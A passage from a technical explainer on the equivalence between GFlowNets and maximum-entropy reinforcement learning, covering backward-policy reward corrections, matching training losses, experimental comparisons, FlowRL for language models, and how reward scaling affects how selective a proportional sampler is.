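Other splits also work. If the backward policy assigns 3/4 of x4's flow to s1, then s1 carries 2.5 units and s2 carries 3.5, so the forward policy changes, but x4 still receives 2 of the 6 units. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) states that any backward policy with positive probabilities gives a consistent set of flows and a matching forward policy, which we obtain by passing the rewards backward through the graph. This works because, by a lemma in *GFlowNet Foundations*, the products of the backward probabilities along each path from s0 to an object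 always sum to 1. A backward policy therefore divides an object's reward among its paths, whereas the uncorrected recursion gives every path the full reward.

### Correcting the reward

Tiapkin and colleagues fix a backward policy in advance and add its logarithm to the reward of each construction step:

r(s→s′) = log P_B(s|s′),

with log R(x) still received on finishing x. Their Theorem 1 states that, with λ = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the optimal maximum-entropy policy is then exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy for that P_B.

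In the example, the two steps into x4 now have reward log(1/2), and every other step has reward 0. From s1, x3 is worth log 1 and x4 is worth log(1/2) + log 2 = log 1, so s1 has value log(1 + 1) = log 2. From s2, x4 is again worth log 1 and x5 is worth log 3, so s2 has value log(1 + 3) = log 4. The start then has value log(2 + 4) = log 6, as it should.

| Object | Reward | Paths | Target | Uncorrected policy | Corrected policy |
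|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| x4 | 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| x5 | 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

The values log 2, log 4 and log 6 are the logarithms of the flows through s1, s2 and s0. This is the second half of Theorem 1, and it also provides the proof. Start at the finished objects, where V(x) = log R(x) = log F(x). If V(s′) = log F(s′) holds for every state that can follow s, then

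Q(s→s′) = log P_B(s|s′) + log F(s′) = log F(s→s′).

The log-sum-exp of these Q-values over all s′ is the logarithm of the total flow out of s, so V(s) = log F(s), and the same argument applies to each earlier state, back to the start. The policy exp(Q − V) is then F(s→s′)/F(s), which is the definition of P_F. The value at the start state is log Z, so an agent that has learned accurate values has also learned the normalizing constant, which would take too much computation to calculate directly.

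Their Proposition 1 covers policies that fall short of the optimum. Let q be the distribution over whole paths that a policy produces, and let p be the target distribution over paths, in which each path ending at x has probability R(x)/Z times the product of its backward probabilities. For any policy,

value at s0 = log Z − KL(q‖p).

This has the same form as the identity for single draws, but applies to paths. Ignoring how the sampler built an object cannot increase the KL divergence. So the divergence between the policy's distribution over returned objects and the proportional target is at most the shortfall in value.

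The uncorrected policy from the example scores log 6 − 0.059 on the corrected objective. Its distribution over molecules differs from the target by the same 0.059 nats, because it uses the two paths into x4 equally, as the target does. But the bound can be loose. A policy that returns all three molecules in the right proportions but always reaches x4 through s1 has zero sampling error, yet its value falls short by 0.231 nats because P_B splits the two paths evenly. A small shortfall therefore guarantees accurate sampling, but a large one may only mean that the policy splits the paths differently from P_B.

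Changing the temperature λ while leaving the step rewards at log P_B raises the backward probabilities to the power 1/λ along with the reward, so they no longer add to one. At λ = 2 in the example, the intended weights are the square roots of the rewards, which give the three molecules probabilities of 0.241, 0.341 and 0.418. With the step rewards unchanged, the policy instead returns them with probabilities 0.211, 0.423 and 0.366, so x4 is again more likely than x5. At λ = 0.5, x4's probability is too low, at 0.167 instead of 0.286. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that multiplying the step rewards by λ fixes this. The policy then samples in proportion to R(x)^(1/λ), which is the Boltzmann policy expected from the single-draw theorem.

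Deleu and colleagues build this scaling into a more general theorem. They require only that the rewards along each complete path add up to

log R(x) + λ Σ log P_B(s|s′), summing over the steps of the path.

The final distribution doesn't depend on how the total reward is spread over the steps. Deleu (2024) writes out the proof line by line in his doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, using the same cancellation as before. The probability of a path depends only on its total reward, so at temperature λ each path into x has probability R(x)^(1/λ) times the product of its backward probabilities, divided by a constant. These products sum to 1 over all paths into x, which leaves R(x)^(1/λ) over the constant. Without the correction, each path contributes 1 instead of its product, and the sum is n(x).

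The more general version lets a designer give partial credit for a promising half-built object, provided that the credits add up correctly by the end. It also allows a backward policy in which the probability of a previous state depends on more of the path than just the current state.

### Dividing by the number of paths

Independently of Tiapkin and colleagues, Mohammadpour and colleagues found a correction that can be stated without a backward policy. The bias multiplies each reward by n(x), so they divide the reward by n(x) in advance. Intermediate steps have zero reward, and the reward for finishing x is log R(x) − log n(x). In the example, x4's reward drops from 2 to 1 on each of its two paths, so s1 and s2 again have values log 2 and log 4, and the policy is the same as before.

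The path-count correction is a special case of the theorem of Deleu and colleagues. It uses a backward policy that moves from s′ to s with probability n(s)/n(s′), which favors previous states that can be reached in more ways. When these probabilities are multiplied along a path from s0 to x, the intermediate counts cancel and leave n(s0)/n(x) = 1/n(x), so the backward policy makes all the ways of building x equally likely.

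Mohammadpour and colleagues prove that, among all policies that sample objects in proportion to reward, the one that makes each object's paths equally likely has the highest entropy over paths. This entropy is the entropy over objects plus the average uncertainty about which path built a given object. Proportional sampling fixes the first term, and making an object's paths equally likely maximizes the second.

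Choosing uniformly among previous states does not always maximize the entropy over paths. Their simplest example has one finished object and three paths to it: through s1, through s2, and through s2 then s1. A uniform backward policy gives these paths probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. The path-count policy chooses s1 as the last stop with probability 2/3, because two of the three paths reach the object from s1. Each path then has probability 1/3, and the entropy rises to log 3, or 1.10 nats. Both policies sample the object perfectly because it is the only one, and they differ only in how widely they explore the paths to it.

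The number of paths to a state, n(s), is 1 for the start, and for every other state it is the sum of the counts of its possible predecessors. For realistic problems the table of counts grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Mohammadpour and colleagues propose learning the counts instead. They show that log n(s) solves a soft Bellman equation on the same graph with the arrows reversed and every reward set to zero, so the methods used to train the sampler can also estimate its correction.

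Errors in the learned counts distort the sampling distribution when the correction subtracts the logarithm of the count from the final reward. If the estimate for x4 is 1.5 instead of 2, the three molecules get weights of 1, 2.67 and 3, and x4 appears 40 percent of the time instead of 33. If the estimates instead define a backward policy, with probabilities that add to one over the possible previous states, errors only change how the reward is split among the paths to an object. Mohammadpour and colleagues note that the target distribution over objects is then correct as long as the estimated counts are positive.

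### What changes if the backward policy is learned

The equivalence assumes that P_B is fixed before training starts. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), which treats the equivalence as established background, explains that fixing P_B keeps the step rewards independent of the policy being trained, as standard reinforcement learning theory requires. GFlowNet users often train P_B together with P_F, so the rewards change during training.

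Tiapkin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their result. They suggest analyzing it as a game in which one player sets the rewards through P_B and the other looks for a good forward policy. In his thesis, Deleu cites it as the main reason that GFlowNets are not simply a special case of reinforcement learning, though he adds that learning P_B inside a reinforcement learning program would be just as easy in practice.

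The limitation affects the theory of training more than the target distribution. Proposition 1 holds for every choice of P_B, so no pair of forward and backward policies can score above log Z, and any pair that reaches log Z samples objects in proportion to reward. Learning both policies allows more pairs to reach log Z, but it no longer guarantees that there is a single optimal forward policy or that the agent's problem stays fixed.

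### Graphs with loops

Some construction problems allow the sampler to return to a state it has already visited, as happens when turning the faces of a Rubik's cube and in many standard reinforcement learning environments. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence to these cases after redefining flow.

Without loops, the flow through a state is proportional to the chance that a path passes through it. With loops, this definition can make the flow into a state differ from the flow out. Suppose a path goes from a to b to c, and each time it reaches c, it either ends or returns to b with equal probability. The path is certain to step from a to b and from b to c, and it has a 0.5 chance of ever stepping from c back to b, so 1.5 units of flow would enter b and only 1 would leave. Morozov and colleagues instead count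 the expected number of visits. On average, the path steps from a to b once, from c to b once and from b to c twice, so 2 units enter b and 2 leave.

If the backward policy gives every arrow positive probability, paths have a finite expected length. When such a policy is fixed, exactly one forward policy still matches it, and the link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning still holds. If the backward policy is also learned, paths may grow very long during training, looping many times before they finish, so Morozov and colleagues penalize the total flow.

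### Chance in the environment

So far the sampler has chosen each next state directly. Adding a fragment to a molecule in a computer always gives the same molecule, but a robot may slip, and an agent that asks a person a question does not control the answer. When the sampler does not fully control the next state, weighting paths by their reward is no longer equivalent to maximizing reward plus entropy, as the gamble in the previous section showed.

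Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a risky action returns 2 or −2 with equal probability. Returns are on the scale of log-reward, and λ = 1. Weighting each trajectory by its probability times exp(return) gives the safe action a weight of e, or 2.72, and the risky action a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76. The resulting policy takes the risky action 58 percent of the time. The policy that maximizes expected return plus entropy depends only on the average returns, 1 and 0, so it takes the risky action with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent of the time.

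In the recursion, the difference lies in how Q treats an uncertain next state. Levine derives both versions:

trajectory weighting: Q = r + log E[ exp V(s′) ],

entropy-regularized control: Q = r + E[ V(s′) ].

When the next state is certain, the two are the same. Otherwise the first is larger, and Levine calls the resulting behavior risk-seeking. Trajectory weighting is equivalent to assuming that the agent can shift the odds in its favor, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true odds. In the example, it assigns the gamble a value of 1.33, which is what the gamble would be worth if the agent could raise the chance of the good outcome from 50 to 98 percent with a penalty of 0.60 nats.

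The first formula ranks actions by the average of R, while the second ranks them by the average of log R. Whether the first is too optimistic depends on what R measures. If R were something people wanted more of on average, such as grams of a product, it would be right to value the gamble at 3.76, above the safe action's 2.72. Levine's objection applies when the returns themselves measure what people want, as they normally do in reinforcement learning.

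*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts both formulas into one family by giving the agent's policy and the environment's behavior separate KL penalties. Equal weights produce trajectory weighting, which is risk-seeking. An infinitely strong penalty on the environment keeps the odds at their true values and produces entropy-regularized control. Reversing the sign of the environment's penalty makes the agent plan for worse luck than the true odds imply. In the example, a reversed penalty of the same size cuts the risky action to 9 percent. The risk-seeking case is used partly because its Bellman equation is linear and its solution can be estimated by averaging over simulated runs of the uncontrolled system.

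Neither formula makes the agent sample outcomes in proportion to reward. The outcomes 2 and −2 have rewards e² and e⁻², so a proportional sampler would produce the first about 55 times as often as the second. But whenever the agent takes the gamble, the coin makes the two equally likely, whatever the policy. Mohammadpour and colleagues point out the same problem in an earlier extension of GFlowNets to random environments. In a deterministic graph, a solution exists whenever the finished objects are reachable, but with chance steps there may be none. They cite a later formulation by Jiralerspong and colleagues that avoids it but has so far required the graph to be a tree.

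## Are the training methods the same as well?

Two training methods can share an optimum but differ in how they reach it, or whether they do. GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning share an optimum, and their training methods also overlap. GFlowNet researchers borrowed ideas from reinforcement learning from the start, and several of their losses turned out to exist there already.

### Trajectory balance and path consistency

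Trajectory balance, a widely used GFlowNet loss, compares two ways of calculating the flow along a complete path. In a correct flow they agree:

Z × (product of P_F along the path) = R(x) × (product of P_B along the path).

A network supplies P_F and an estimate of Z, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

L_TB = ( log Z + Σ log P_F(s′|s) − log R(x) − Σ log P_B(s|s′) )².

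If this is zero on every path, the sampler is exact.

Path consistency learning is a reinforcement learning method that Nachum and colleagues published in 2017. It starts from the soft Bellman equations, which imply that r(s→s′) + V(s′) − V(s) = λ log π(s′|s) at every step of the best policy. Adding up the steps from a state a to a later state b cancels the values in between, and the loss squares whatever is left over:

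L_PC = ( V(b) − V(a) + Σ [ r(s→s′) − λ log π(s′|s) ] )².

Now substitute the quantities from the corrected problem: V = λ log F, r = λ log P_B and π = P_F. Every term contains a factor of λ, so

L_PC = λ² ( log F(b) − log F(a) + Σ log P_B(s|s′) − Σ log P_F(s′|s) )².

For a complete path, F(a) is Z and F(b) is R(x)^(1/λ), the reward at temperature λ. The expression in brackets is then the trajectory balance difference with its sign reversed, which squaring removes. For part of a path, the squared expression is a related GFlowNet loss, subtrajectory balance. Earlier papers had noted the similarity, and Deleu and colleagues proved that the match is exact. The factor λ² does not move the minimum, and in plain gradient descent, changing the step size cancels it.

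The three molecules x3, x4 and x5 have rewards 1, 2 and 3. An untrained sampler chooses each step uniformly, so each of the four paths has probability 1/4. If its estimate of Z is correct, at 6, and P_B splits x4 evenly between its two paths, trajectory balance compares 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 with 3 on the path to x5. The log difference is −0.693, and squaring it gives a loss of 0.480. Path consistency at λ = 1 gives log 3 − log 6 + log 4 = 0.693, and therefore the same loss. Each of the other three paths compares 1.5 with 1 and has a loss of 0.164.

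### Detailed balance and soft Q-learning

Detailed balance applies the same idea to single steps. In a correct flow, F(s)P_F(s′|s) = F(s′)P_B(s|s′), because both sides equal the flow from s to s′, and the loss is again the squared difference of the logarithms. Soft Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s→s′) by pulling each prediction toward r(s→s′) + V(s′). At λ = 1, with Q = log F(s→s′) and r = log P_B, the prediction misses its target by

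log F(s) + log P_F(s′|s) − log P_B(s|s′) − log F(s′),

which is the difference that detailed balance squares.

The two methods usually arrange their networks differently. Soft Q-learning can compute both the policy and the state values from a single network for Q, whereas detailed balance has separate outputs for P_F and F. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning also has a version with separate outputs, called a dueling architecture. Their Q-learning also computes V(s′) from a delayed copy of the network, so each update moves the prediction toward the target without changing the target. Detailed balance normally adjusts both, so the updates can differ even though the loss formula is the same.

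Deleu and colleagues found another pair of matching losses for problems in which every partly built object is also a valid final object, such as a graph that grows by one edge at a time. The flow that stops at s must equal R(s), so F(s) = R(s)/P_F(stop|s). A GFlowNet loss called modified detailed balance uses this formula to compute F from the policy instead of training a separate network for it. The researchers derived a version of soft Q-learning that also needs only a policy network, and the two losses again differ by a factor of λ².

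### Trajectory balance and policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They sample paths, calculate the return of each, and make the paths with high returns more likely. In the corrected problem at λ = 1, the return of a path, including its entropy bonus, is

G = log R(x) + Σ log P_B(s|s′) − Σ log P_F(s′|s),

so the trajectory balance loss is (log Z − G)². Its gradient with respect to the policy is 2(log Z − G) times the gradient of the path's log-probability. A training step therefore raises the probability of paths with G above log Z and lowers the probability of the others. This is a policy gradient step with log Z as its baseline, a number subtracted from every return to reduce noise.

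For the untrained sampler above, the path to x5 has G = log 12 = 2.485, and the other three have G = log 4 = 1.386. The baseline is log Z = 1.792, so sampling the path to x5 makes it more likely, and sampling any other path makes that path less likely. If the estimate of Z were 1, the baseline would be 0 and every sampled path would become more likely. The average over many samples would still favor x5 by the same amount, but single updates would be much noisier.

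Tiapkin and colleagues combine their formula for the value with an earlier result by Malkin and colleagues to show that the average trajectory balance gradient is twice the gradient of KL(q‖p), where q is the sampler's distribution over paths and p is the target's. This holds only if the paths come from the current policy. Trajectory balance and path consistency also allow training on stored or deliberately exploratory paths, as GFlowNet users often do, but the average update is then no longer a policy gradient.

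### The first tests

The first experiments on the equivalence, in 2023 and 2024, used problems that are small by current standards. Deleu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning methods trained on the corrected reward with their GFlowNet counterparts on three tasks.

In the first task, the sampler assigned one of five values to each of six variables, in any order, to match a known distribution over the 15,625 combinations. The tests covered four patterns of dependence between the variables and used 20 random seeds. Trajectory balance and path consistency performed alike and beat the other methods, and detailed balance performed like soft Q-learning. However, every combination can be reached by the same number of paths, 6! = 720, so the sampler would match the right distribution on this task even without the correction.

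The second task was to sample networks of dependence among five variables according to their posterior probability given data. The matched methods again performed alike, including the pair that needs only a policy. Soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm with no GFlowNet counterpart, did worse on average, mainly because its training was unstable.

The third task was larger. The sampler built evolutionary trees for the species in six datasets, with higher reward for trees that need fewer mutations. Here the exact distribution is out of reach, so they measured the correlation between a tree's log-probability and its log-reward on 1,000 sampled trees:

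| Dataset | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.7797 | 0.7399 | 0.9141 | 0.8695 |
| DS2 | 0.8550 | 0.8309 | 0.8811 | 0.8922 |
| DS3 | 0.5833 | 0.6137 | 0.8649 | 0.8474 |
| DS4 | 0.9178 | 0.9177 | 0.9285 | 0.8965 |
| DS5 | 0.9688 | 0.9690 | 0.9633 | 0.9712 |
| DS6 | 0.9526 | 0.9542 | 0.9496 | 0.9615 |

Trajectory balance and path consistency give almost identical results on DS5 and differ by 0.04 on DS1. Even when losses are proportional, runs can differ because of random starts and network designs, and the table has no error bars to show how much of the gap is noise. Averaged over the six datasets, the gap is 0.016 between trajectory balance and path consistency, and 0.021 between detailed balance and soft Q-learning. The gap between the two GFlowNet losses, trajectory balance and detailed balance, is larger, at 0.077.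 In this test, the choice between whole paths and single steps mattered more than the choice between a GFlowNet and reinforcement learning.

The correlation cannot be used to detect a wrong temperature, because it is 1 both for a perfect sampler and for one that samples in proportion to the square of the reward.

In 2023, Tiapkin and colleagues tested whether an existing reinforcement learning algorithm could compete with GFlowNet losses. They used Munchausen DQN, a variant of soft Q-learning, with P_B fixed to be uniform. On two- and four-dimensional grids with high rewards near the corners, Munchausen DQN approached the target distribution faster than trajectory, detailed or subtrajectory balance with the same P_B.

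They then generated molecules meant to bind to a protein, in a space of about 10^16 states. Munchausen DQN had a better correlation with reward than trajectory or detailed balance and about the same correlation as subtrajectory balance. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three. The last task was to fill in strings of 120 bits, with reward falling exponentially with the distance to the nearest of 60 hidden strings. Munchausen DQN matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on correlation, except in one setting where subtrajectory balance did better.

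### Why reinforcement learning lost in 2021

These results contradicted the paper that introduced GFlowNets, in which Bengio and colleagues had found the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and soft actor-critic worse than GFlowNets at the same kind of molecule task. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, PPO ran with a temperature below 1 and soft actor-critic adjusted its temperature during training, but proportional sampling requires a temperature of λ = 1. Neither algorithm received the intermediate rewards log P_B.

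Each mistake changes the target distribution. In the three-molecule example, λ = 0.5 without intermediate rewards gives weights of 1, 8 and 9, so a perfectly trained policy would return x3 with probability 0.056 instead of 0.167, and x4 with probability 0.444 instead of 0.333. The 2021 comparison therefore tested reinforcement learning on a different problem.

*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* gives a slightly different account, in which the 2021 version of PPO had no entropy term and so aimed at the single best molecule. The two accounts agree about the missing intermediate rewards, but they are not independent, because Tiapkin and Morozov co-wrote both papers.

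### Proximal policy optimization

The 2026 paper returned to PPO and made it work. PPO saves effort by using each batch of sampled paths for several updates, and it clips the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the batch. Reusing a batch causes a problem when there is an entropy bonus, because the stored returns include the old policy's entropy, which becomes out of date as the policy changes. The paper derives the correction, which is a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one at each step, with a weight of exactly 1.

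Removing this penalty made little difference with four passes over each batch, but with 16 or 32 passes, training stalled further from the target. Clipping is also needed, because without it training was unstable at eight passes and failed at 16.

With only one pass per batch, the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient, and it still matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on a grid, on short DNA sequences and on small molecules written as strings. If trajectory balance on the sampler's own paths has the same average gradient, the advantage can come from less noisy gradient estimates. Trajectory balance subtracts one constant from every return, while reinforcement learning has better estimators that count only the rewards still to come and subtract a learned value for each state. Among the five estimators the paper compared, the more refined ones generally gave better results.

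For larger problems the paper reports a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The lower bound averages over the sampler's own paths and falls short of log Z by KL(q‖p). The upper bound averages over paths to samples from the target and exceeds log Z by KL(p‖q), so it rises when the sampler misses objects. On a 16-by-16 lattice of magnetic spins (2^256 configurations), at the weaker of two coupling strengths, the gap between the bounds was 0.35 for the new PPO, 0.55 for trajectory balance and 101 for detailed balance. At the stronger coupling, PPO and trajectory balance were nearly equal. On molecules built atom by atom, trajectory balance matched PPO on the lower bound but did much worse on an approximation of the upper bound, which suggests that it missed whole groups of molecules.

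Such rankings depend on the details of the test. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported better results for TRPO, another policy gradient method, than the 2026 paper obtained on its own grid. The main reason was that Niu and colleagues had set the reward in the nearly empty regions between the corners ten times higher, which made the corners easier to find.

### Learning the backward policy

The proofs above hold P_B fixed, but learning it along with P_F often speeds up convergence. Training both on the same loss works less well for Q-learning, where it can be slower than leaving P_B uniform.

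In *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024) proposed alternating updates to the two policies. After each batch, they adjust P_B to make the sampled paths more likely in reverse. They then update P_F with any GFlowNet or reinforcement learning method, using the rewards that the new P_B defines. Both updates aim to reduce KL(q‖p). In the three-molecule example, a sampler that returns the right proportions but always reaches x4 through s1 has a loss of 0.231 nats when P_B is even. P_B would learn to give s1 all the probability, reducing the loss to zero without changing the sampler.

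Gritsaev and colleagues prove that the average distribution over paths converges to a correct one if P_B stabilizes and the forward learner keeps up with the changing rewards. Existing algorithms are only conjectured to meet the second condition. On a four-dimensional grid, the method converged fastest when they combined it with Q-learning or detailed balance. It also helped in several settings on molecules built atom by atom. On molecules built from ready-made fragments, none of the methods for learning P_B found clearly more high-reward molecules than a uniform P_B did. They suggest that the fragments already give the problem enough structure.

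*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* uses the same technique and reports faster convergence on the grid, but no benefit for molecules written as strings, where the backward policy can only choose which end to remove a symbol from.

### Training language models to match a reward distribution

For text written from left to right, P_B is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to language models that solve math and programming problems. They present it as a shift from reward maximization to matching the reward distribution. Their starting loss for an answer y is

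( log Z + log π(y) − βr(y) − log π0(y) )²,

where π0 is the original model, β = 15, and a small network estimates Z for each question. Its optimum is π0(y)exp(βr(y))/Z, the familiar target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at λ = 1/15. They prove that the loss has the same average gradient as the KL divergence from this target, up to a constant factor.

The loss that they actually train on is different. Long answers made the gradients explode, so they divide log π(y) and log π0(y) by the number of tokens. Setting the new loss to zero gives

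log( π(y)/π0(y) ) = (number of tokens) × (βr(y) − log Z).

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this multiplies β by 1,000, which brings the temperature close to zero. Training also rescales each reward by the mean and spread of a group of eight answers, so the target shifts as the model improves. The proof applies to the loss before these changes.

On six math benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4 percent with FlowRL, 43.3 with PPO and 38.3 with GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others to the same question. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.6 with FlowRL, 32.0 with PPO and 32.5 with GRPO, but on the AMC 2023 competition it scored 54.5 with FlowRL and 64.5 with GRPO. FlowRL also led on three programming benchmarks. Another language model, acting as judge, rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

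These gains are hard to attribute to reward matching. GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues write it, also has a KL penalty toward the original model, so both methods are regularized. FlowRL also uses clipped weights, borrowed from PPO, to correct for answers sampled from an older version of the model. Without them, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6 to 26.7, a drop almost three times as large as FlowRL's lead over GRPO.

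*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to direct a second, fixed model through multi-step tasks. The paper describes its version of trajectory balance as equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Replacing it with GRPO lowered the scores on all 14 benchmarks. On the 2026 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the score fell from 70.0 to 53.3 percent, but removing only the backward policy lowered it by the same amount.

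That backward policy also differs from the one in the theorem. Each history in Zhang and colleagues' setup has a single predecessor, so its backward probability should be 1. They instead train a second policy to predict each action given its result, and use its predictions as extra weights in the target. The experiment supports their whole training recipe more than it supports sampling in proportion to reward.

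"GFlowNet" and "reinforcement learning" therefore refer to the same kind of objective. Without its practical changes, FlowRL's loss has the same optimum as a policy gradient method with the same reward and original model and a KL penalty of weight 1/15.

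## How strongly does a proportional sampler favor high reward?

A perfectly trained proportional sampler may barely prefer high-reward objects or may return almost nothing else, depending on how widely rewards vary under the base distribution.

The sampler returns x with probability π0(x)R(x)/Z, where Z is the average reward under the base distribution, E_0[R]. Averaging R over these probabilities gives

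E_π[R] = Σ π0(x) R(x)² / Z = E_0[R²] / E_0[R].

The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

E_π[R] = mean × (1 + variance / mean²),

with the mean and variance of R both taken under the base distribution. For the objects with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a uniform base, the mean is 2.5 and the variance 1.25, so the average reward rises by 20 percent, from 2.5 to 3.0. Always returning D would raise it to 4. With the base that gives the four objects probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 2 and the variance 1, and the average rises by 25 percent, to 2.5. If every object has the same reward, the variance is zero and the sampler just copies the base.

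### KL divergence as a measure of selection

The KL divergence from the base measures how selective a policy is. Suppose we draw from the base and keep only the draws that fall in a set with probability q. Each object in the set becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). Keeping half of the draws gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and keeping one in a hundred gives 4.6. We can convert any policy's divergence into an equivalent fraction of draws kept. In the uniform example, the proportional sampler's 0.106 nats corresponds to keeping 90 percent of the draws, and the maximizer's 1.386 nats to keeping 25 percent.

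Proportional sampling makes an object x R(x)/E_0[R] times as likely as under the base, and the sampler's KL divergence from the base is the average logarithm of that ratio over its own samples. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the divergence is at most the logarithm of the factor by which the mean reward rises. If proportional sampling doubles the mean reward, its KL divergence from the base is at most 0.69 nats.

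KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare object changes greatly. If a policy raises one object's probability from one in ten billion to one in a hundred and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is only 0.17 nats. This matters when a few objects have enormous rewards by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a policy may then achieve very high reward with no real benefit, despite a KL penalty.

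### When the same rule is mild or severe

Suppose the log-reward r is normally distributed under the base distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Proportional sampling reweights this density by exp(r), which shifts its mean from μ to μ + σ² without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two distributions is σ²/2, and the mean reward grows by a factor of exp(σ²).

| σ | KL (nats) | Equivalent fraction kept | Mean reward multiplied by | Base percentile of the median sample |
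|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1.01 | 54th |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 2.7 | 84th |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 7 | 55 | 98th |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 90 | about 8,100 | 99.9th |

Every row uses the same sampling rule and the same temperature, λ = 1. At σ = 0.1, we could hardly distinguish the sampler from the base. At σ = 3, half of the sampler's outputs have a higher reward than 99.9 percent of the base's. So we can't tell how strongly a proportional sampler favors high reward unless we know the spread of the rewards.

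The pattern cannot hold for every σ if there are finitely many objects. With a uniform base over a million objects, no policy can have a divergence from the base above log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and σ²/2 reaches that limit at σ = 5.3. Beyond this point, a few of the best objects account for most of the total reward, and the proportional sampler behaves almost like a maximizer.

The normal example may also help explain why expected reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence when developers train language models on human feedback, an observation that Korbak and colleagues left open. At temperature λ, the mean log-reward rises by σ²/λ and the divergence is σ²/(2λ²), so the rise equals σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This explanation is at best partial, because it compares optima at different temperatures, whereas the observation concerns successive stages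 of training.

### Choosing the scale of the reward

People who build these systems usually start with a score, such as a predicted binding strength, and have to decide how to turn it into a reward. If the scores of A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the base is uniform, several natural choices give quite different samplers:

| Reward | Chance of returning D | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
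| score | 0.400 | 3.00 | 0.106 |
| 10 × score | 0.400 | 3.00 | 0.106 |
| score + 10 | 0.280 | 2.60 | 0.004 |
| score − 1 | 0.500 | 3.33 | 0.375 |
| exp(score) | 0.644 | 3.49 | 0.439 |
| score⁴ | 0.723 | 3.67 | 0.658 |

A maximizer returns D in every row. Adding a constant c to every score raises the mean but doesn't change the variance, so the proportional sampler's gain in average score shrinks to variance/(mean + c). If the sampler instead draws in proportion to exp(score), adding a constant has no effect, but multiplying the scores by ten strengthens its preference for D.

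For molecule generation, Bengio and colleagues rescaled their predicted binding scores so that most fell between 0 and 10, because a GFlowNet needs positive rewards. They trained one model on the rescaled score and another on its fourth power. As expected, the second model produced higher-scoring molecules. Tiapkin and colleagues later used exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16 on the same task.

Only 233 of the 300,000 molecules in the dataset behind those scores scored above 8. As a rough illustration, suppose that the dataset is the base distribution, and that those 233 molecules score exactly 8 and all the others 4. With an exponent of 1, each good molecule is twice as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, but there are over a thousand ordinary ones for each good one, so a proportional sampler would return a good one only 0.16 percent of the time. An exponent of 4 raises this to 1.2 percent,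 10 to 44 percent, and 16 to 98 percent.

The effect of an exponent also depends on the zero point. If two molecules have scores of 8 and 4, raising the scores to the sixteenth power gives a ratio of 65,536. If the rescaling had put the scores between 10 and 20, the same molecules would have scores of 18 and 14, and the ratio would be only about 56.

The standard grid test has the same sensitivity. In one version, the grid has 4,096 cells, 16 of which are peaks with a reward of about 2.5, and every cell also has a small background reward. If the background reward is 0.1, it totals about 410 across the grid, while the peaks total about 40, so even a perfect sampler lands on a peak less than one time in ten. Lowering the background reward to 0.001 reduces its total to about 4. Bengio and colleagues varied the background reward to make the peaks harder to discover, but this also changes how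 often a perfect sampler visits them.

### How concentrated the optimum is for language models

Training a language model with a KL penalty uses the exponential version, with a reward of exp(score/λ). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the optimum looks like at the settings that developers use. For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, leaving

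log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) ) + ( score(y₁) − score(y₂) )/λ.

A weight of λ = 0.001 has been described as a common choice. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the original model and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10^43. An entropy bonus with the same weight gives the same factor.

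*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every action a positive probability if the base does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few actions. The proof is correct, but positive probability is a much weaker property than diversity, because a response with probability 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

In another example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one response scores 0.75 and another 1.0, but the original model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely as the second. The two are equally likely in the optimum at λ = 0.132. At λ = 0.5, the first is still about four times as likely, while at λ = 0.01 the second is about ten billion times as likely. Only a modest range of λ would let the sampler return both regularly and still give much weight to the score.

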